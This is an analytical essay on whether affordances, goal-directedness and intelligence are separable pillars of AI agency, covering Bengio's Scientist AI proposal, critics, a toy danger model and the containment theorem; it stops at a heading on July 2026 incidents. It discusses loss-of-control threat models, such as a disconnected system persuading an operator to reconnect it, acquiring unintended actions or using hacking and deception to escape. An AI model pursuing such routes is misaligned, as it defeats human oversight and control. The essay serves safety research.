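# Are affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence independent parts of AI agency?

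## The three pillars and the claim that removing one is enough

In AI research, agency is a system's capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals. A program that plans a journey, compares prices and buys the tickets without further instruction has much more agency than a pocket calculator, which has almost none. The leading AI companies now put much of their effort into programs of this kind, which they call agents. Much of the literature on catastrophic risk from AI is about what would happen if very capable agents pursued goals that conflict with human interests and people could no longer stop them, an outcome researchers call loss of control.

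Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, has proposed reducing this risk by separating the components of agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that agency rests on three pillars. Affordances are the actions available to a system, which determine its power to change the world. Goal-directedness is preferring some outcomes over others and acting to favour them. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason from it. On their account, dangerous agency needs all three, so a developer could make a system very intelligent and avoid most of the danger by holding back either affordances or goal-directedness. Critics doubt that the pillars can be separated so easily, and the disagreement bears directly on what a laboratory should build.

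### What the pillars are

The scheme starts from decision theory, the formal study of choice. In decision theory, a rational agent is anything that behaves as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose the actions with the highest expected utility. Bengio and colleagues relax this definition, because real actors maximise only approximately, but they keep its central idea that agency is about choice. The pillars correspond fairly closely to the parts of the definition: intelligence supplies the beliefs, goal-directedness the preferences, and affordances the set of actions to choose from. Each pillar is a matter of degree, so agency is too.

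The paper's limiting case for affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, a paralysis that leaves the mind intact. According to the paper, such a person has zero affordances and cannot act causally on the world, however intelligent he or she may be. That fits the total form of the condition. In the more common form, patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down, and some hold conversations that way, which suggests that zero affordances is hard to reach. The paper makes a similar point about AI systems. A system in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, keeps some affordances as long as human operators interact with it. Internet access adds many more, and the paper argues that the internet is not a narrow channel, since the head of an organisation could today do the whole job remotely.

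LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that Bengio founded in 2025, later published *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which ranks example systems by how much they can do. A weighing scale is at the bottom because it only shows a number. A chess-playing robot ranks slightly higher because it can move the pieces. A language model connected to the internet ranks far higher because it can write to people, search databases and run programs.

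Bengio and colleagues call an agent goal-directed if it "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one of two outcomes in its environment that are otherwise on a par. Their plainest example is a chess program. The rules of chess define winning and losing as possible ends of a game but don't make either one better, so the program's preference for winning is an addition to the rules. One could build a program with exactly the same knowledge of chess that plays to lose.

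Their second pair of examples is more technical. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, is not goal-directed if it learns by log likelihood, the standard method of scoring probabilistic predictions. A classifier that artificially gives one category twice the weight of another does have a preference. A short calculation shows what they have in mind. Suppose that among scans of a certain appearance a share *p* show a tumour, and that the classifier must report a probability *q* of a tumour. Log likelihood gives it a score of log *q* when there is a tumour and log(1 − *q*) when there is none, so its average score is

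*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is highest at *q* = *p*. The best report is simply the true frequency. Now let the designer count every tumour case double. The first term becomes 2*p* log *q*, and the best report moves to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Where the evidence is evenly balanced, at *p* = 1/2, the classifier now reports two thirds. Had the designer doubled the healthy cases instead, it would report one third. Nothing in the scans accounts for either shift. Somebody had to choose a direction, and the choice could as well have gone the other way, which is the sense in which the authors call a goal arbitrary.

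The example sets a low bar for goal-directedness, though. The weighted classifier favours a particular answer but has no preference about whether patients fall ill. The definition refers to outcomes in the environment, and fears about loss of control concern systems that steer towards such outcomes over many steps. A classifier with a weighted scoring rule is far from being such a system. Still, the example shows that the paper treats an objective that follows from the observations alone as neutral, and any weight somebody adds to it as the beginning of a preference.

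Bengio and colleagues infer from the arbitrariness of goals that a goal needs a persistent state, a lasting record inside the system of what it has chosen to value. A system that forgets the boiling point of water can find it again by observing the world, but one that forgets whether it was supposed to win or lose at chess can't find out by studying the game. It therefore has to store that choice to keep pursuing the goal.

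How much this requirement excludes depends on what counts as a state. A neural network that takes a board position and immediately outputs a move keeps no memory between moves. Its preference for winning is stored in its weights, the fixed numbers set by training. If weights count as a state, every trained network has a persistent state and the requirement excludes very little. Otherwise, the network has no goal by this test, even though chess programs are the paper's standard example of systems that have one. The 2026 definition keeps the idea that a goal requires a choice between alternatives but drops the remark about state, which seems safer.

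Whether a language model is goal-directed depends on how it is trained and used. The 2025 paper holds that a model trained only to reproduce the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but that developers typically make it goal-directed afterwards by training it to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. The paper adds that even the untuned model can serve a goal if a scaffold, a program around the model, writes the goal into its input at each step. Fornasiere and colleagues are more guarded. They say that such a model is not goal-directed "as a predictive model", relative to the texts it learned from, but that it can "easily" acquire goal-directedness in use.

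Intelligence, the remaining pillar, covers learning, memory and inference. It does not imply a goal, since a system may know a great deal about how to win at chess without having any goal of playing. But according to both texts, a more intelligent agent can make finer and better targeted choices of action because it has a richer set of concepts. In this scheme, intelligence therefore by definition raises the value of whatever affordances and goals a system already has.

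### How strong the claim is

The scheme is of practical interest because of the claim that removing one pillar is enough, which the 2025 paper makes in more than one strength. Bengio and colleagues state that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they have described, including deception, manipulation, hacking and self-preservation against human wishes. They conclude that eliminating any one of the three would be enough to mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". This conclusion is weaker than the premise allows, because if the dangers require all three pillars, removing one eliminates all of those dangers. Shortly afterwards, they describe the same argument as having shown that removing a single pillar is enough "to eliminate agency altogether", which is again the stronger claim.

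The middle version is the one worth testing, because the pillars are matters of degree. Eliminating a pillar means reducing it to zero, but real designers lower it by some amount, and an argument about zero does not settle how much risk remains at a low but positive level. The paper appears to allow for this, since its own design limits two pillars for redundancy.

The wording had softened by 2026. Fornasiere and colleagues call an entity agentic "to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars", whereas the earlier paper had called it agentic if it could make choices in all three senses. They also present the idea that "removing any one pillar substantially reduces the associated risks" as a "starting point" rather than a claim, and they do not say that any category of risk disappears. This version is easier to defend but offers less reassurance, because a substantially reduced risk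 of catastrophe might still be large.

Two one-sentence arguments support the claim that removing one pillar is enough. A highly intelligent system with strong goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction.

The argument about affordances is close to a tautology, so it holds only at the limit, for a system with no effect on the world at all. Anything that people consult has some effect through them. The argument about goals has more content. An undirected system with control of a power grid could do serious damage by accident, but the claim is that such damage would not accumulate. Bengio (2025), in the April talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, explains why. A mistake by an AI system may kill somebody, but getting rid of humanity would take a great many coordinated actions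 over a long period, perhaps by many AI systems, and he argues that coordination on that scale requires an intention. This is plausible for the extreme outcomes that worry him most and much less so for ordinary accidents, so the claim about goal-directedness is best restricted to those extreme outcomes.

Neither sentence covers removing intelligence, which LawZero does not want to do. The 2025 paper does discuss it. Developers can confine a system's competence to one field, such as driving or medical imaging, and might be able to operate it safely if its capabilities are limited enough, even though it acts and has goals. The paper adds that some risk remains, partly because narrow systems could collude with one another.

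Both versions of the claim concern only loss of control, not misuse by people. A system with no goals of its own could still help someone with bad goals design a weapon, and Bengio and colleagues say that preventing misuse requires separate technical and legal safeguards.

### Where the idea comes from

Bengio and his co-authors say that their scheme builds on the conceptual frameworks of David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. They cite only Krueger for the sentence about eliminating one property.

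Krueger presented his view in a talk to a workshop on safe and trustworthy agents at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 2025 paper gives the talk's title as "Safe and trustworthy agents: an oxymoron?" There is little written record of the talk, which the conference lists without an abstract as Krueger (2024), *Invited Talk 4*. A second-hand account appears in *Scientist AI*, a set of notes on talks that Bengio gave in 2025. According to the notes, Krueger named intelligence, affordances and "self", meaning internal goals and intention, and held that any two of these together are safe but all three are dangerous. The exact wording deserves little weight, because this is a listener's record of Bengio's summary of Krueger's talk. If it is roughly right, Krueger's version was blunter than the one that Bengio and his colleagues published. The notes also say that even a little affordance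 can make an agentic oracle dangerous, which fits badly with "any two are safe". An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Whether this caveat was Krueger's or Bengio's, it implies that a pillar must be greatly reduced before the system becomes safe.

It is harder to tell how much of the scheme is Tegmark's. The 2025 paper credits him with a framework in a passage that does not describe it. For his contribution, the paper cites a February 2025 column by Alexander Hurst in *The Guardian* and a moment in the video of a conference session held on 7 February.

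In the April talk, Bengio used a simpler division, in which harm requires both an intention to harm and the capability to do it. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would stop the growth of capability, so he concluded that scientists could change the outcome by working on intention. That judgement explains why his programme works on goals and does not try to limit intelligence. It rests as much on a forecast about the industry as on any theory of agency.

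### The design that depends on the claim

The Scientist AI is meant to put the claim to use. Bengio and colleagues describe it as non-agentic because it lacks affordances and goal-directedness, not because it lacks general intelligence. The 2025 version has two parts. A world model proposes causal theories to explain the available observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. A user supplies a question and a possible answer, and the machine returns the probability that the answer is correct, averaged over all the theories and weighted by how well each is supported. It keeps no memory between queries. Each query has one correct probability given the world model, so a perfectly trained machine could not choose an answer for its effects, though a real one only approximates this. Fornasiere and colleagues rearrange the parts into a generator, which proposes hypotheses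 and arguments freely, and a neutral estimator, which judges them and controls what the generator may do. They also rewrite the training data so that a claim appears as somebody's claim ("Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth") and not as a fact, and they aim for consequence invariance, under which the later effects of a prediction never influence what the estimator learns. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with existing assistants, which developers train to please, whereas the central predictor is never trained to act in the world. The intended uses are scientific research, helping to build safer AI, and serving as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action would do and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The work was still under way in March 2026.

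### The charge that intelligence brings the rest with it

Soon after the paper appeared, readers raised doubts in the comments under *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, the LessWrong post that presented it. One argued that a system is an agent if people act in any way on its advice. Another thought it a mistake to let the use of a model decide whether the model is an agent. Under the definitions above, the second reader has the stronger case if we consider only the model. But the first reader had noticed that the definitions don't settle whether to measure the pillars in the model alone or in the larger combination of model, software and people.

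A more direct objection appears in *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, also on LessWrong. The critic thinks it a good idea to describe risky systems by their affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, "even if enough intelligence can lead to the other two trivially", but judges the plan as a whole "not doable". The 2025 paper gives some support to the claim that intelligence can lead to affordances. Bengio and colleagues grant that skills such as persuasion and hacking in a sense "open the door to a richer set of actions in the real world". They make no similar concession about goals, though they list several ways in which agency might emerge in their system unintentionally.

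A critic who makes this charge can accept that removing a pillar would reduce the danger and still hold that nobody can remove one, because a system intelligent enough to be worth building would develop goals or find new ways to act, whatever its designers had left out.

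## What it would mean for the pillars to be independent

Whether this charge succeeds depends on what "independent" means, and it could mean at least four things. The weakest claim is that affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence are distinct concepts, so that one can describe how much a system knows without mentioning what it prefers. A stronger claim is that some real systems have one pillar without another. A still stronger claim is that the pillars are causally independent, so that raising one leaves the others unchanged. The fourth claim, containment, is that a limit on one pillar continues to hold while another grows.

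Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Shape and size are distinct concepts, yet no solid object has one without the other. In a steam boiler, temperature and pressure are not causally independent, because heating the water raises the pressure. Containment is still possible, because a safety valve can keep the pressure below a limit as long as it lets steam out as fast as the fire produces it.

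A laboratory that wants a very intelligent system with few affordances needs containment. It has to show that its restrictions can withstand any tendency of intelligence to widen affordances, but it doesn't have to prove that there is no such tendency. Demonstrating the tendency would refute causal independence but wouldn't by itself show that the restrictions will fail. A proof that intelligence and affordances are distinct concepts would also establish very little about safety.

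### Systems with one pillar and not another

A household thermostat has one affordance, switching the heating on and off, and almost no intelligence, since it learns nothing and reacts to a single reading. It still seems to have a goal by the test that Bengio and colleagues propose. Somebody set the dial to 20 degrees, though nothing in physics makes 20 better than 15, and the device acts to keep the room at that temperature. The position of the dial is a persistent state that records this choice. The thermostat is in one respect a better example of something with a goal than their weighted classifier, because its preferred outcome lies in the environment.

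Other writers are reluctant to call a thermostat an agent. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat merely reacts, and agency in the stronger sense begins when a system selects, sequences and revises its behaviour in relation to an aim. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) treats the thermostat as a classic example of why behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency. Both objections are about agency as a whole, so they are compatible with giving the thermostat a low score for goal-directedness. A system also needs some intelligence to revise its behaviour in relation to an aim, so the first paper's stricter account builds some intelligence into goal-directedness.

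A computer virus, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can have much wider affordances. One that reaches a hospital's network may be able to delete patients' records. But a conventional virus follows fixed instructions and learns nothing from the computers it infects. The Morris worm of 1988, which was like a virus but spread without attaching itself to other programs, slowed or disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Engineers worked out how to stop it within days, and it could not change its methods in response. This fits the narrower form of Bengio's claim, that a system without intelligence can do serious damage but is unlikely to escape human control for good.

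It is less clear whether a virus has a goal, because its code reliably leads to more copies but nothing in it compares one outcome with another. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a clearer case of affordances without a goal: a robot that selects its movements entirely at random. It can move and knock things over without help, but its movements serve no purpose.

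The most important case is the pretrained language model, which has learned only to predict text. It has a great deal of knowledge but few affordances of its own, and Bengio and colleagues hold that it has no goals. Dung disagrees, following Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. Dung thinks we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But he denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because it does not continuously seek out or maintain any state.

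These two verdicts are hard to reconcile. A pretrained model outputs a prediction and stops, so it doesn't obviously maintain any state either. The difference may be that we can foresee what a calculator will display without talking about goals, whereas nobody can work through a large model's arithmetic by hand. But then the model's goal would depend partly on the limits of our understanding, which Dung wants to avoid, since he says goal-directedness consists in objective patterns of behaviour. In any case, the definition of Bengio and his colleagues requires a preference about the state of the world outside the text, and accurate text prediction is not one. The dispute is mostly about how little a system can do and still count as goal-directed.

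A person with locked-in syndrome is again the natural example of intelligence and goals without affordances. Dung considers patients who can communicate with their eyes but cannot otherwise move. He classes them as agents with diminished agency because they lack what he calls efficacy, the ability to affect the world without somebody else's mediation. In contrast, *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* defends the view that the brain's capacity for agency is no smaller when the body can't carry out its intended actions. On that view, affordances belong to an agent's circumstances, not to the agent. This matters for safety because circumstances can change while the agent stays the same. An intelligent AI system with harmful goals and no affordances would then be a dangerous agent held back by its circumstances, and calling it non-agentic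 would be misleading.

The pillars are distinct concepts, and some systems have much of one and little of another, although people can disagree about what counts as having none. These examples can't show more than that, because each describes a person or a machine at one level of intelligence, and the language model is the only machine among them with much knowledge. To test causal independence, we would have to make the same system more intelligent and see whether its goals and affordances changed.

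### Necessary conditions that produce one another

The argument that removing one pillar is enough to prevent dangerous agency assumes that such agency needs all three. This assumption leaves open how the pillars depend on one another.

Fire shows that conditions can each be necessary without being independent. It needs fuel, oxygen and heat, and removing any one of them puts it out. But heat also helps supply the other two. It drives flammable vapour out of wood, which provides more fuel, and in a closed room where the fire has used up most of the oxygen, it can crack a window and let in fresh air. Removing the oxygen stops the flames only while the oxygen stays away. A room that is still very hot can flare up again as soon as somebody opens the door.

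The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Suppose a developer disconnects an intelligent, goal-directed system from the internet, and the system then persuades an operator to reconnect it. Containment would have failed, but this would not refute the claim that dangerous agency needs affordances, since the system would have sought the connection because it needed one. A developer can therefore use an argument from necessity to identify which conditions are worth removing, but has to find out separately whether they can be kept from the system.

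### An illustration with numbers

A toy model makes the effect of a coupling easier to see. It is only an illustration: the numbers have no units, and nobody has measured them in a real system. Let *A*, *G* and *I* stand for affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let danger be their product:

*D* = *A* × *G* × *I*.

Multiplication builds in necessity, since *D* is zero whenever any pillar is zero. Now set *G* at 0.5 and suppose that the designers have restricted affordances to 0.05. In one version of the model, this restriction holds whatever happens to intelligence. In the other, a goal-directed system finds additional ways to act as it becomes more intelligent, so that

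*A* = 0.05 + 0.8 × *I* × *G*.

The 0.05 represents granted affordances, the actions the designers meant to allow. *A* as a whole represents effective affordances, the actions the system can carry out.

| Version of the model | *D* at *I* = 0.2 | *D* at *I* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| *G* = 0.5, affordances fixed | 0.005 | 0.0225 |
| *G* = 0.5, affordances coupled to *I* and *G* | 0.013 | 0.18 |
| *G* = 0, either version | 0 | 0 |

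With fixed affordances, danger rises in proportion to intelligence, by a factor of 4.5. With the coupling, it rises by a factor of about 14. Multiplying out the formula shows why:

*D* = 0.05 × *G* × *I* + 0.8 × *G*² × *I*².

The second term contains the squares of both intelligence and goal-directedness, because each now contributes to danger directly and through affordances. At high intelligence, this term is much larger than the first. If the designers withdrew every affordance they had granted, the 0.05 would become zero, but at *I* = 0.9 danger would fall only from 0.18 to 0.16. Lowering *G* from 0.5 to 0.1 instead would cut danger to about 0.011, a seventeenfold reduction. With fixed affordances, the same change would cut it only fivefold.

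A coupling between two pillars may thus depend on the third. In this version, intelligence widens affordances only in a system that has some goal, so at *G* = 0 effective affordances stay at 0.05 however intelligent the system becomes. This is the hopeful case for a design like the Scientist AI, because the critics would be right about the coupling in agents, but it would not operate in a system without goals.

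But intelligence might also widen affordances regardless of the system's goals, because companies may give more tools and permissions to more capable systems. If *A* = 0.05 + 0.4 × *I*, the figures at *G* = 0.5 are the same as before. But at *G* = 0.1 and *I* = 0.9, danger is 0.037, more than three times as high as under the other coupling. At *G* = 0, danger is still zero, but only because the model multiplies by zero. Affordances have still risen to 0.41, and anyone who then supplied a goal would have a powerful agent.

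The result would be different again if intelligence produced goals. With *G* = 0.5 × *I* and the original formula for affordances, danger at *I* = 0.9 would be about 0.15. A designer who started with a system that had no goals could not keep *G* at zero as intelligence rose. The toy model can't establish which of these couplings is real, but it shows that "the pillars are coupled" is too vague an objection, because the case for removing goals still holds if the coupling works through goals but is seriously weakened if intelligence creates them.

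Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, placed a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. The agent could go left, go right or visit a cue that revealed where the cheese was. Once it entered an arm, it could not leave. They calculated the agent's empowerment, a measure of how much its choice of action determines what it will observe next. If *n* actions lead to observations that don't overlap, empowerment is log₂ *n* bits.

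Before visiting the cue, the agent has three actions but only 1 bit of empowerment. Left and right each have an even chance of leading to cheese or a shock, so their expected results are the same and the agent in effect has two options. After the cue, all three actions have different and predictable results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The agent has the same three actions as before, but learning one fact has given it more control, so its effective affordances depend on what it knows. Its knowledge also depends on its control, because it needs some control to reach the cue.

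Whether this happens depends on the agent's preferences. According to Wilson and colleagues, an agent that prefers to see the same observation repeatedly will enter an arm first, and its empowerment will drop to zero. The maze has the same structure as the toy model's hopeful case, in which a coupling between two pillars depends on the third.

The result depends on how one counts outcomes, though. In a standard software version of the maze, observations also record the agent's position, which makes 24 possible observations. Every action then leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. The paper uses a simpler maze for this reason. It also argues that as empowerment grows, external controls lose their effect and governance has to work by shaping an agent's preferences. The maze doesn't test that conclusion, because it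 includes neither external controls nor attempts to shape the agent's preferences.

### Definitions that answer the question in advance

In the maze, whether the agent gained affordances depended on the measure. The choice of definition matters even more for intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They based this on what psychologists' many definitions had in common. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of rival definitions, still treats it as a separate definition.

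Their formal version describes an agent π as a rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. The agent's success in that environment, *V*(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect, which may not exceed 1. Its intelligence is the weighted sum of its success in all computable environments:

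Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

*K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute this sum exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure still gives intelligence a precise meaning, on a scale from the simplest reactive agents to an ideal one.

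On this definition, intelligence cannot be independent of the other pillars. An agent scores highly by acting to obtain reward, which requires both actions and the pursuit of a goal. A system with only one possible output cannot affect its rewards, so it scores the same as a stone, however much it knows. Taken literally, the measure would give the same score to a person with total locked-in syndrome.

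Legg and Hutter discuss an older definition of intelligence as the capacity for knowledge and the possession of it, and ask whether a library would then be intelligent. In their view, knowledge is not enough unless the agent can use it for some purpose. They allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

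This last step is doubtful for a system that answers questions. We can observe whether its answers are right, and they may be very useful to the people who asked. Legg and Hutter's framework can accommodate such a system. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess has no effect on the coins, and the player is rewarded for predicting well. An oracle could excel in all environments of this type. But it would still score lower than an agent that also did well in environments where success required changing something, because the definition treats the ability to change things as part of intelligence.

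Bengio and colleagues define intelligence by knowledge and reasoning, without reference to goals, so they can ask whether knowledge tends to produce goals. Legg and Hutter's definition already ties intelligence closely to goal pursuit, so a critic who relies on it hasn't shown anything about what will happen inside a Scientist AI. Bengio can't infer from his own definition that a system with enormous knowledge will remain without goals either, because that depends on how the system is trained and used.

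Even his definition doesn't separate the pillars completely. Bengio and colleagues describe planning as a special kind of reasoning, so a system that gets better at planning becomes more intelligent. They also refer to the "sensory affordances" that a system needs to observe its place in the world. If observing counts as an affordance, the ability to acquire knowledge depends on at least that affordance.

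Dung instead divides agency into five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (functioning without somebody else's prompting), efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). A system has a profile across all five, and one system is more agentic than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. Intelligence is not one of the dimensions. Bacteria are minimal agents on this account because they avoid harmful substances, even though they aren't intelligent.

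His account separates conceptual relations from empirical ones. He considers goal-directedness basic: without at least a minimal goal, a system scores zero on everything else, so the robot that moves at random is not an agent. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another, meaning a system could score high on any combination of them and low on the rest. He also says that planning and acting for reasons require a non-trivial degree of intelligence, and he expects the ability to plan far ahead to correlate strongly with general intelligence in animals and AI systems. These claims are consistent because two dimensions can be conceptually distinct even if systems that are high on one are nearly always high on the other.

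Some of Dung's higher grades, however, include intelligence by definition. A highly autonomous system relies on what it has learned and can develop goals that its designer did not intend. A highly goal-directed system represents how valuable different outcomes are and how its actions would lead to them, then calculates which action is best. A thermostat may have a minimal goal without intelligence, but a system couldn't be highly goal-directed in Dung's sense without some knowledge of the effects of its actions. So even if the pillars are independent at low grades, they may not be at the high grades, where the risks that concern Bengio arise.

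*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) makes the most explicit attempt to separate agency from intelligence. Boddy and Joseph complain that existing benchmarks for AI agents mix the two, since counting completed tasks rewards both reasoning ability and independent pursuit of a goal. If they are right, rising scores on such benchmarks can't show that intelligence brings goals with it, because the test supplies the goal and the score doesn't isolate intelligence.

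Boddy and Joseph would measure agency by three properties instead of these benchmarks. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without human oversight. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They propose reading these properties from a language model's internal activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect whether a feature is present. A control system would then shift the activations in the relevant direction until the reading reached a chosen level. Regulators could use the readings to set limits for particular industries or a ceiling for all systems.

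Boddy and Joseph tested none of this. They build on work by Yida Chen and colleagues, who used probes to detect and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Extending that work to properties that appear only over many actions is a considerable step, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their approach needs empirical validation. They also assume from the outset that agency is independent of intelligence. Yet they write that a system operates independently by making reasonable assumptions from context and the available data, and that it persists by adapting its strategy when an initial approach fails. A more intelligent system would be better at both, which makes the assumption seem doubtful.

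Researchers could test for independence by turning down goal persistence in a model and checking whether it still answered factual and reasoning questions as well as before. They could then repeat the test on more capable models to see whether the same setting still restrained them. The proposed ceiling on agency depends on that second result, since a regulator would need the ceiling to keep working as models improved.

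## Whether intelligence can find its own means of acting

For affordances, the critics' charge comes down to an argument with three premises:

- Every deployed system has some channel to the world, since a system without any output would be useless.
- Its designers do not know everything that the channel allows.
- A more intelligent system discovers more of what the channel allows.

If these are all true, a system's effective affordances grow with its intelligence, even if the affordances its designers granted stay the same. A restriction that was adequate for one model might then be inadequate for its successor.

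A keypad lock shows how this could happen. Suppose a door's keypad takes a four-digit code and shuts down permanently after ten wrong attempts. Someone who guesses at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting in (10 in 10,000). Someone who correctly infers that the code is the owner's birthday has only 366 codes to choose from, which raises the chance to about 2.7 per cent. Someone who spots the code in a photograph of the hallway is certain to get in. The door is the same in all three cases, and the owner has not given anyone permission to enter.

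But none of this knowledge would help if the owner had bricked up the doorway. Intelligence can help an AI find actions its designers didn't mean to allow, but only if the set-up allows them. How far its effective affordances grow therefore depends on how much the set-up already allowed beyond what the designers intended.

### Affordances are relative to whoever acts

The word "affordance" comes from psychology. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, James Gibson uses it for what an environment offers an animal. He holds that one can measure an affordance only relative to that animal. A surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one. By the same reasoning, a ladder affords climbing to a person but not to a horse.

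Affordances depend on an animal's skill as well as its size. Gibson says that a lake may afford swimming, but only to an animal equipped for it "by nature or by learning". A child who learns to swim therefore gains a new affordance, even though the lake hasn't changed.

In this example, learning gives the child access to something that was already there. Gibson thinks the natural environment may contain many affordances that no animal has yet used. But he also describes how people alter their surroundings to change what these afford, for instance by building stairways on steep slopes. An intelligent system could discover an affordance by noticing that a file it needs is open to everybody. It could also create one by writing a program that does what no existing tool can do, or by persuading an operator to give it a password.

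Whether systems only discover affordances or also create them affects how the pillar can be measured. If they only discovered them, a designer could in principle list everything an environment allows and use the same list for every system placed in it. If they also create them, the list has to include whatever each new tool or permission makes possible, and then whatever that makes possible in turn. It also becomes harder to say where the system ends. In an earlier chapter, *The Meaningful Environment*, Gibson observes that a tool in use is almost a part of the user's body, so the boundary between an animal and its environment can shift. A program that an AI system has written for itself and keeps using is a similar case, and someone who inspected only the model as its developer delivered it would miss that program.

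Bengio and colleagues define affordances as the extent of a system's possible actions "and thus" its capacity to create desired outcomes. But having the same possible actions does not mean having the same capacity. Everyone at the keypad can press the same ten digits in any order, yet some people are much more able to open the door than others. Greater intelligence does not change affordances if they are the list of possible actions. If they are instead the capacity to bring about outcomes, greater intelligence increases them almost by definition, and the critics would be right without having shown anything about AI systems.

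The claim becomes informative when one asks how much more a cleverer system can achieve in a particular environment. It can achieve nothing more behind the brick wall, but a great deal more at the keypad. A designer can get some idea of the difference by running a capable system in a test version of the environment and recording what it manages to do, but this gives only a minimum, because a better system may find actions that the test system missed. A list of permissions is even less informative, because it shows only what somebody intended.

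### What designers can know in advance

Every deployed system almost certainly has some channel to the world, but channels differ enormously in how many outputs they allow. A system that can only report a probability as a whole percentage has 101 possible outputs, however intelligent it is, while one with an open internet connection has no comparable limit. Greater intelligence might still let the first system choose among its outputs to greater effect, depending on who reads them.

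The claim that designers don't know everything a channel allows is plausible for large software systems, where security researchers regularly find flaws that the makers overlooked. It is less plausible for a small device with a simple specification. Some critics want to make the stronger claim that complete knowledge is impossible in principle, and a theorem from computer science appears to support them.

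In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy must solve the "harming problem", which means deciding, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. They prove that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

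Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or will run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can solve it. Suppose, though, that somebody had a perfect harm checker. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. When that has finished, do something that harms humans.

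The first step is only a calculation, so it harms nobody. The new program therefore causes harm if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise never reaches the second step. Running the harm checker on the new program would thus show whether *T* halts on *I*. Since this would solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible, no such checker can exist.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular restricted system will fail. Even when no single procedure can settle every case, people may still be able to settle a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. These are the simple abstract machines that write the most symbols on a blank tape, among all machines of the same size that eventually stop. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. At the time of the paper, mathematicians had not worked out whether about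 40 machines with five states ever stopped. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case completely and had a computer check the proof.

Engineers use the same distinction. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has certain properties, works for restricted classes of programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in safety-critical fields such as train scheduling. They argue that it can't help with a superintelligence, because such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They think machines need this generality to help with problems like epidemics and poverty. But this is an assumption about what people will build and doesn't follow from the theorem, so a designer willing to accept a less versatile system can reject it.

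The definition of containment is also very demanding because it requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action. A more cautious strategy could block any program it had not shown to be harmless. It would then never let a harmful program through, but it would stop many useful ones. It could also impose a time limit, since anyone can find out whether *T* halts within a million steps by running it for that long.

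More importantly for the pillars, the proof assumes that a calculation in isolation harms nobody, and it gives the program a harmful operation to perform afterwards. It is therefore about predicting whether a system will use a harmful action it already has, while the critics' argument is about systems that acquire actions nobody gave them. The proof also doesn't address the effects of intelligence, since the program that defeats the checker is two steps long and not intelligent. The theorem is a good reason for designers not to expect a universal test for harmful behaviour, but it is not evidence that effective affordances grow as systems become more intelligent.

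### The incidents of July 2026

The remaining premise is that a more intelligent system discovers more of what its channel allows. This is true only if the system looks. The visitor with the photograph might recognise the code but not want to go in. Bengio and colleagues expect loss of control to become more likely as capability rises, because an AI system needs enough skill in areas such as hacking and deception to free itself. But they are describing agents, which would have a reason to use those skills.

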